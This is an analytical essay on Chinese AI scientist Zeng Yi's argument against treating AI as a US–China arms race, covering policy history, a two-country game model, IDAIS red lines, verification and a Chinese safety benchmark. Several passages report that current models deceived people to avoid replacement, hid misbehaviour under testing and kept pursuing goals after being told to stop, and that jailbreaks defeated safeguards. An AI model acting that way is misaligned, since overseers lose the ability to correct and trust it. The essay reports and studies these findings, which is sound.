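# Zeng Yi's objection to framing AI as a US–China arms race

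## Who Zeng Yi is and how AI came to be called a US–China race

Zeng Yi is a Chinese AI researcher who argues that countries must not let AI development turn into an arms race. He says one country could perhaps build the first superintelligence (an AI that surpasses humans in every kind of intellectual work) by itself, but making it safe for everyone takes cooperation. He made this argument in a dialogue with the commentator Peng Fei, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), roughly "Why the world is watching superintelligence", which appeared that January in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English a month later.

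People in Washington usually describe AI as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. Zeng objects to this race framing. The last two US administrations both built policy on it, though they agree on little else about AI.

### Zeng's posts and how close they stand to the state

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. He works on brain-inspired AI, which uses computer models that imitate how the brain is built, and on the ethics, governance and safety of AI. In a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, he described present AI systems as effective tools that process information without understanding it, according to Yenching Academy's account, *Zeng Yi*.

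He is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study and try to reduce the risks of AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Several bureaus of Beijing's city government set up Beijing-AISI in September 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Zeng's deputy, Wei Kai, runs the AI institute of a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Beijing Normal University, which collaborates with Beijing-AISI, names the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as its supervisor. The university lists tasks for the institute ranging from research on long-term AI risks to helping "amplify China's voice". The institute also appears to test Chinese models for safety, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their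 Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

Of Zeng's posts, his seat on the national expert committee on AI governance brings him closest to the central government. The committee is under the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Singer and colleagues describe it as a high-level body that helps shape policy. In 2021 it published ethical norms, including one that AI should always remain under human control. Its chair was Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The committee gives advice, while the ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China write the binding rules.

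Outside China, Zeng served on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the secretary-general convened in 2023 to advise on international governance. Its Chinese members were its only tie to the Chinese state.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University and Zeng's Institute of Automation. Beijing-AISI is not a member, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted at the time. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a UN audience a slide with a name very close to CnAISDA's current Chinese name. Several groups were then competing to become the national institute.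 CnAISDA, the one that emerged, has its address at Tsinghua, and Zeng is one of several prominent scientists in its leadership, alongside Xue and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao.

DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, but noted that some members sit under ministries and that the state supervises all of them. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has acted as CnAISDA's main public voice, says it has government support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, has publicly confirmed this. It also reports that the association had no staff or budget of its own. By July 2026, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance was describing CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety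 institutes abroad (*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026).

CnAISDA mostly talks to foreigners. It doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do, and it imposes no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think that its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backs it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If they are right about the government's motive, the experts' worry is only limited evidence about Chinese policy.

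Zeng is a state-employed scientist with advisory roles. None of his posts makes him a government spokesman, but none of his Chinese posts is independent of the government. People on both sides of the American debate tend to overlook this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, lists Zeng's warnings among statements by China's president, premier and vice premier as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. Conservative critics of the Senate forum where Zeng and Xue spoke in April 2026 called the Chinese guests "top Chinese AI governance officials". Both treat Zeng's views as a signal from Beijing, which his posts support only weakly. His posts are an even weaker basis for judging his argument, because whether safety needs cooperation depends on facts about AI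 and states, not on who employs him.

### How the framing took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a detailed history of the idea. Transformer is a news site on AI policy, and the article is openly hostile to the framing, so its chronology is more useful here than its verdict. It also discloses that the site's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded some of the think tanks that influenced the Biden administration.

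The history begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense circles noticed immediately, and a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Also in 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most tasks. He also told them that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

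Technology companies also used the comparison to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The framing became government policy largely through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to both the chips and the equipment.

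ChatGPT came out a month later, and three ideas then spread among officials: that AGI was only a few years away, that it would arrive suddenly in a "fast takeoff", and that whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. These ideas depend on each other. If progress is gradual, a country that is six months behind stays roughly six months behind, which it can tolerate. If AI systems start improving AI systems very quickly, a six-month lead might matter more than all of a country's other military and economic assets. Officials who accepted all three ideas had a strong reason to slow China down, and restricting its access to chips was the obvious way to do it.

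The best-known statements of this view are two essays from 2024. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying key chips to its rivals, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in exchange for political change. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund based on that thesis, and Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

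In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally proposed the idea to Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted for the report. They wanted multiyear government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defense procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. One of the members, Jacob Helberg, later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

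The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". That week the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm financial markets. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. In July the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, a self-described "roadmap to win the race" that opens with the words "America is in a race to achieve global dominance".

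After Biden left office, the US government kept describing AI as a race with China but changed much of its policy. Under Biden, winning meant keeping advanced chips away from China. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Companies that want export controls and companies that want them removed both cite the race with China.

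On September 12, 2026, Amodei, whose 2024 essay had urged democracies to scale up fast, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Four months earlier, he and Xi Jinping had agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI.

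### What "race" can mean

Calling AI development a US–China race implies that the two countries are after the same thing, that one of them will get it first and keep the benefits, and that a Chinese win would endanger the United States and democracy generally. To people who accept these claims, anything that slows American developers helps China. The plausibility of each claim depends heavily on what the countries are supposedly racing to achieve, which people who use the word "race" often don't specify.

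Sometimes they mean commercial competition. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, which makes sense if market share is the goal. This kind of contest has no fixed end, and the loser of one round can compete in the next. Much of China's published policy also fits this description. Its AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of AI by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

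In a military arms race, by contrast, each side puts AI into its weapons, intelligence and planning because it expects the other to do so. Wang was describing this kind of race when he told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest will win. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Chinese side is much harder to see. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a state-led Chinese push for AGI, conceded having no view into China's defense sector.

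Another race is the one to superintelligence, which the congressional commission called for, although it used the term AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Zeng uses the term for a general-purpose tool that approaches or reaches the human level, and he sees wide uses for it. The technology the commission wanted the US to acquire first is close to what Zeng calls superintelligence. An American and a Chinese expert could easily disagree about "AGI" without noticing that they mean different systems.

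This is the only race in which a decisive strategic advantage seems likely enough to dominate policy, and the only one in which loss of control matters as much as who comes first. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the *People's Daily* dialogue, Zeng names it as a core risk of superintelligence, along with the failure to give the system goals that match human values. A government that mostly fears a rival's decisive advantage will want to reach superintelligence first, but getting there first won't reassure one that mostly fears losing control, because a country that cannot control its superintelligence hasn't gained an advantage over anyone.

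The Chinese text puts "arms race" in quotation marks, and Zeng's next sentence is about who builds the first superintelligence. By "arms race" he means the race to superintelligence. He isn't objecting in this passage to Chinese and American companies competing for customers, and figures on chip sales or defense budgets aren't by themselves evidence for or against his objection.

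## What Zeng argued at the UN in 2023 and in People's Daily in 2026

Zeng was warning about an AI race before ChatGPT existed. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a set of 15 ethical principles published in May 2019, call for global cooperation on governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race". Zeng spoke for the principles at the time and called AI "a common challenge for all humanity", according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). This was more a statement of goodwill than an argument, because he didn't explain why one country couldn't manage the challenge alone. He began to give a reason at the UN in 2023.

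### The Security Council briefing of July 2023

The Security Council held its first debate on AI on July 18, 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and then Zeng. Zeng introduced his remarks as his "personal view", according to the verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023). China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government later in the meeting.

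Zeng told the Council that nobody should trust existing AI systems as responsible agents, because they don't understand anything. He said they should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries, where they might exploit human weaknesses such as distrust. He added that humans must have real control of all AI-enabled weapons, which they lack if a system gives its operators more information than they can take in, and that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

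He then said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He thinks that AI understands nothing, and that this is part of the near-term danger, because an AI system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life or death are. In the long term, he worries about superintelligence, because humans "have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution may take decades. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* carried Zeng's own text of the speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the next day. That text describes the risk slightly differently, as AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind".

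In the briefing, Zeng said that his team's preliminary research suggested people may have to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment, and that humanity might have to decide on this together. He returned to the idea in his 2025 lecture at Peking University. According to Yenching Academy, he said that humans have overwhelming power over ants but hardly ever think of protecting them, and that a superintelligence might regard humans in the same way.

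This is an unusual argument for international cooperation because it is about the example humans set rather than rules for developers. It also seems weak. Zeng didn't tell the Council how kinder treatment of other species would give a machine a reason to protect people. If AI is supposed to learn its values from records of human behavior, a single developer could try to select better records without any other country's cooperation.

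Zeng proposed a Security Council working group on AI for peace and security, arguing that experts would agree on technical matters more easily than diplomats. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in setting up a global framework.

Zeng mentioned neither the United States nor a US–China race. He came closest when he remarked that the five permanent members of the Council, among others, had published AI strategies with some common ground. Guterres called for a "race", but one to develop AI for good, and Clark worried about competition between companies. The briefing is good evidence that Zeng feared extinction and wanted cooperation by 2023, but it doesn't show that he was already objecting to the race framing.

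At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, Zeng, who by then also held a chair at Renmin University, repeated the line about extinction almost word for word. He added that nobody will ever be able to build a mathematically safe AI, as the news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

### The People's Daily dialogue of January 2026

In their dialogue, Peng Fei asked Zeng how countries could keep blind competition from ending in loss of control when some developed countries had the accelerator "pressed to the floor". Zeng answered that an "arms race" would do immeasurable harm, and that cooperation is essential for making superintelligence safe, even if it isn't essential for building the first one. He would rather slow down a little and get the safety foundations right.

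Earlier in the dialogue he explained why he expects safety to be so hard. A superintelligence might be conscious and have thoughts that humans can't follow, and its capabilities could magnify a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a disaster. Developers now teach models human values mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Zeng thinks this probably won't work on a superintelligence. He also pointed to research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misbehavior when they noticed they were being tested. If today's systems do this, he said, superintelligence is a much greater worry.

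The English excerpts in China Daily differ from the Chinese text on which countries have the greater duty to prevent reckless development. The English refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies", where Peng and Zeng wrote "developed countries" with advanced technology. China officially counts itself as a developing country, so the Chinese wording puts the extra burden on the United States and its allies, while the English wording also puts it on China.

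Zeng's argument supports the English version better. Countries close to building a superintelligence plausibly have a greater duty because they are the most likely to cause a catastrophe. China's developers are second only to America's, so by that reasoning China has the duty too, whatever its income per person.

The excerpts also leave out Peng's questions, one of which contains the claim that everything else depends on, that the effects of a loss of control would cross borders. Peng words this most clearly, but Zeng accepts it in his answer, where he warns that blind development without rules would make risks spill over (a phrase also missing from the English) and could put human society as a whole in irreversible danger.

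### The argument in premises

Zeng has not laid the argument out formally. Put together from the briefing and the dialogue, it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, or one that humans cannot control, could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this.
3. Countries that race to build one will take less care than countries that don't.
4. The harm would fall on every country, whoever built the system.
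5. Therefore, superintelligence can be made safe for everyone only if countries cooperate, and they should not race.

Zeng mostly takes the third premise for granted, but specialists disagree about it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will worsen as AI becomes more capable. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have progressed. If so, a faster and more open race might be more stable. But Kreps is writing about war between states. A quick race could make war by miscalculation less likely and still leave too little time to learn how to control a superintelligence,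 so I don't think her argument weakens Zeng's much.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that a failed superintelligence would harm everyone. If so, Chinese caution can't protect China from an American mistake, or vice versa. If the harm were limited to the country that built the system, each country would have its own reasons to be careful, and its rivals could ignore its mistakes. The premise is close to true by definition for an uncontrolled system that surpasses humans at everything. It is less obviously true for smaller failures, which one company or country might contain.

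Even if all four premises are true, the "only if" in the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because one country might solve the safety problem, build the first superintelligence and stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Zeng could reply that no country can be confident enough in its own solution to take that chance. He could also reply that a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed Washington would not be safe for Beijing, but the dialogue is mainly about systems that obey nobody. And if no AI can be mathematically safe, as he says, cooperation can't guarantee safety either. A more defensible conclusion is that cooperation would make a catastrophe less likely.

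It also matters whether caution puts a country at a disadvantage. Zeng told Guangming Online, a Chinese news site, in November 2026 that research had shown a model can be highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. If that held for superintelligence, a racing country could take every precaution without falling behind, and it would need no agreement to do so. But in January he had said that developers must not lower guardrails even if these affect capability, and that slowing down was worth it. The two positions are consistent if the November claim is about today's models. By his own account, the methods for making superintelligence safe don't exist yet, so being careful means waiting, and a country that waits may lose the race.

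### A two-country game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much follows from the fourth premise. Two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, or neither does, the expected gain is 0. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 2% if neither does.

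| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff | At L = 20 | At L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | −0.20L each | −4 each | −20 each |
| One races | 15% | Racer: 10 − 0.15L; other: −10 − 0.15L | Racer: 7; other: −13 | Racer: −5; other: −25 |
| Neither races | 2% | −0.02L each | −0.4 each | −2 each |

At L = 20, a catastrophe is only twice as bad as losing the race. If the other country holds back, racing brings 7 and holding back brings −0.4. If the other country races, racing brings −4 and holding back brings −13. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −4. Both would get −0.4 if they agreed to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, so trust alone wouldn't sustain it.

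At L = 100, if the other country holds back, racing yields −5 and holding back yields −2. If the other country races, racing yields −20 and holding back yields −25. Each country now does best by doing what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back yields an average of −2p − 25(1 − p) and racing yields −5p − 20(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.625, so holding back is better only if the other country is more than 62.5% likely to hold back too.

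Racing alone raises the risk from 2% to 15%, so it stops being worthwhile when 13% of L exceeds the prize of 10, at about L = 77. Joining a race that the other country is already running raises the risk from 15% to 20%, so it stops being worthwhile at L = 200. Above 200, restraint is best whatever the other country does. Between 77 and 200, restraint is best only if a country is confident enough that the other will also hold back. The confidence it needs falls from about 94% at L = 80 to 21% at L = 150.

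Both thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing the race, so a smaller prize lowers them in proportion. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and that even a far stronger country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the prize is smaller than believers in a decisive strategic advantage assume. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

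The fourth premise matters so much because one country's restraint isn't enough when the harm is shared. Suppose instead that at L = 100 a catastrophe caused by racing hit only the countries that raced. A country that held back while the other raced would then get −10 instead of −25, which is better than the −20 it would get by racing too. Restraint would be best whatever the other country did, and neither would need the other's cooperation.

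Someone who thinks extinction is far more than 20 times as bad as losing the race might conclude that a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't, but whether this follows depends on how much risk the second racer adds. If a lone racer already brought the risk to 19.5%, a second would add only half a percentage point, and the upper threshold would rise from 200 to 2,000. Holding back alone would then give up the prize for almost no extra safety. Joint restraint becomes more necessary as more of the danger comes from anyone building a superintelligence at all.

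The national-security case typically assumes instead that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful. Suppose a lone racer creates a risk of only 5%. At L = 100, it then gets 5, which is better than the −2 from mutual restraint, while the other country gets −15, which is better than the −20 from joining in. Each country would want to race while the other holds back. The harm would still be shared equally, but the sensible policy for the country that is ahead would now be to race.

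In all these versions, both countries prefer a world where neither races to one where both do. This follows from Zeng's premise and the assumption that racing raises the risk, and it is an objection to treating the race as something a country can simply win. But it doesn't show that either country should hold back on its own, or that the other would follow if it did. An American official could accept Zeng's premise and still favor racing, because they expect China to race or think a US lead would be safer.

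There is little evidence of what each side would do. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while a warning about human survival published that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, did not call for slowing down.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe US–China competition as a stag hunt, but their argument differs from Zeng's because it rests on the kind of good that AI is. The two University of Hong Kong scholars, writing in *Fortune* a few days before Zeng's dialogue appeared, define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy. Their example is the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* where two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses. AI models are different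 because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it, and anyone can run the open models of China's DeepSeek. They compare the two countries to Rousseau's hunters, who can each catch a rabbit alone but need each other to catch a stag.

For Babic and Wong, the stag is partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as escalating because one side overestimates the threat from the other, and partly the commercial gains from developing AI together. It doesn't include preventing extinction. Their reasoning works reasonably well for trade in models and chips, but it doesn't apply to the race Zeng objects to, because only one country can hold a decisive strategic advantage. If that race is a stag hunt, it is because the shared loss is large enough.

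Babic and Wong also move too quickly from the fact that cooperation is the better outcome to the advice that countries should cooperate. A hunter who doubts the others is right to settle for the rabbit. In the game at L = 100, a country that is 60% confident of the other's restraint does slightly better by racing, even though it would much prefer that neither raced. They do recognize that cooperation takes trust and transparency, and they call for international institutions that can settle disputes. Verification is the harder requirement for Zeng's argument, because each country would need good grounds for believing that the other was holding back.

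## The cooperation Zeng supports and how far it has got

Zeng has endorsed several proposals for what countries should do instead of racing. The most detailed come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements. The research organization FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of the statements from Oxford in 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. It doesn't list him for the Shanghai statement of July 2025, but it also omits Andrew Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who were both at that meeting, so Zeng may have signed it too.

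### Red lines and how to enforce them

Twenty-four experts signed the Beijing statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
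- carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things

The other rules depend on the one against misleading regulators, because a system that can fool its testers could pass every test. To enforce the list, a government would need measurable thresholds for words like "unduly" and "substantially". The red lines restrict how AI systems behave, not how fast countries build them, so a country could sign and respect all five and still treat AI development as a race.

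In Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system won't cross lines like those set in Beijing. The authorities would meet in an international body and agree on how to register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. That body could later set standards for checking that each country enforced the rules, and members could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), attributes the urgency to participants' view that highly capable systems were likely within decades and possible at any time.

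The Venice signatories also asked states and donors to fund research on verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other keeps an agreement. They wanted tools, most of which didn't exist yet, that would let a government confirm a developer's test results without learning its secrets, and perhaps one day let a country confirm what another declares about its large training runs.

In his own article that month, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, Zeng (2024) presented cooperation on safety as a way to help AI develop steadily and spread around the world. He did not yet present it as a reason to slow down.

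The Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The signatories of its statement wanted developers to prove their systems safe before deploying them, and countries to agree on red lines specific enough to verify. They met in the days before Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported. Chinese leaders almost certainly knew about the statement, but neither it nor the earlier ones bind any government.

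### The open statements

Zeng also signed three much shorter statements open to a wider public. In one, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest public model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all key actors. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but no leading lab paused.

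Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no policy proposal. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it and kept building more powerful models, and someone who thinks the best way to reduce the risk is for America to win the race could sign it too.

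The October 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, is much more demanding. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Nobody can consistently support both this and a race to superintelligence. None of the three statements obliges a signatory to do anything, but this one is the best evidence that Zeng wants the race to stop, not just become safer.

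It also goes further than Zeng did three months later, when he spoke to *People's Daily* of slowing down a little. A prohibition with no end date could last a very long time, especially if he is right that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI. Scientists would then have to agree on a standard of safety short of proof, which the statement doesn't define.

### A safety test that countries can share

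Beijing-AISI has meanwhile produced a safety benchmark that other countries can use without signing an agreement. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into 94 classes under 20 headings, from privacy violations and hate speech to self-replication and loss of control. Zeng is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The team tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama from the United States and DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen from China. It then attacked them with five kinds of jailbreak, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

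Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest, and the DeepSeek and GPT models were level with them or close behind. Nearly all the models did well on familiar problems like hateful or illegal content. They did much worse on tests of agent behavior, scientific questions with dangerous uses, and catastrophic risks. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a human told them to stop. Jailbreaks also changed the ranking a lot. Llama models had looked robust, but jailbreaks made attacks on them succeed at least several times as often.

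DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long chains of reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary version. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, which would conflict with Zeng's later claim that a model can be highly safe with no real loss in problem-solving. But a single pair of models is weak evidence for a general trade-off, and DeepSeek may have put less work into making the reasoning version safe.

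Tests are easier to share than models because they give away much less. Anyone who receives a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the capability itself and can copy it, adapt it for military use or remove its safeguards. A set of questions and scoring rules mostly reveals what its makers worry about. Each country can run the tests on its own models without sharing the models. Chinese researchers could also test American models without the US government's cooperation, because the developers offer them to the public or publish their weights.

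Even sharing safety tests has limits. Developers can train a model to pass a published test without making it safer. Tests of knowledge about weapons may contain information that governments want to keep secret. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company or an army keeps to itself, and the first superintelligence would probably be such a model. If a government reported good results for it, a rival government couldn't check them.

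### Could either side check?

The same difficulty affects every agreement to hold back, and it is the main practical objection to what Zeng wants. Other countries can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground and may release radioactive dust, but training an AI model does neither. From outside, a data center training a superintelligence looks much like one answering customers' questions, and the trained model is a file that people can copy and move. A government that suspects its rival of training in secret has a reason to do the same.

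The Beijing signatories said that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, 2024). Arms control in that period didn't depend on trust. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missile launchers, in 1972, they relied on satellites to count them. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

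Arms control worked best where each side could see what the other was doing. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which could be detected from far away. It left underground tests legal because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program.

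Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, but easier than limits on biological weapons. The largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the chips. Governments could therefore count chips and data centers fairly well. They couldn't tell from satellite photographs what the chips were computing, so they would need inspectors or hardware that reports how it is used. They would also have to keep tightening any limit, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

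Counting China's chips may be getting harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy under license while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington knows roughly how many chips Nvidia sells to China, but it will know less about those that Chinese companies make for domestic customers.

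Cheating may also bring a bigger advantage than it did in the Cold War. A few hidden missiles made little difference when each side could destroy the other anyway. If the first superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, one hidden project could be enough to win. People who believe this will want nearly perfect verification, which nobody can offer now. People who expect a smaller advantage can accept weaker verification, and in the stag-hunt version of the two-country game, imperfect checks help as long as they make the other side's restraint likely enough. Arms control shows that rivals can make agreements, but it gives little reason to expect one on superintelligence before someone invents better ways to verify compliance.

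Scientists may be the right people to work on that. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting to the manifesto against nuclear war that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control, including how to detect nuclear tests, before their governments signed the 1963 treaty.

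Another reply to the objection is to start with measures that need little verification: a hotline for AI incidents, an agreed list of warning signs, and common methods of evaluation. Each country can try the other's warning signs and test methods on its own models, so it doesn't have to take them on trust.

Hotlines are less dependable, because a government can keep quiet. In 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors picked up the fallout, and an AI accident might leave nothing for other countries to detect. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. These measures also do not address the race itself. A working hotline could limit the damage from an accident, but it would give neither country reason to think the other had slowed down.

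### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far taken up the narrow measures and avoided the wider ones. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both ideas came from the UN advisory body on which Zeng had served. The panel summarizes research without recommending policies, and its remit excludes military AI. The General Assembly scheduled the first two sessions of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help countries agree on warning signs, but it can't restrain anyone. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

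The US has been more willing to talk to China directly. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. China had resisted saying so publicly until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Zeng had asked the Security Council for the same commitment 16 months earlier, though nothing indicates that he influenced the agreement.

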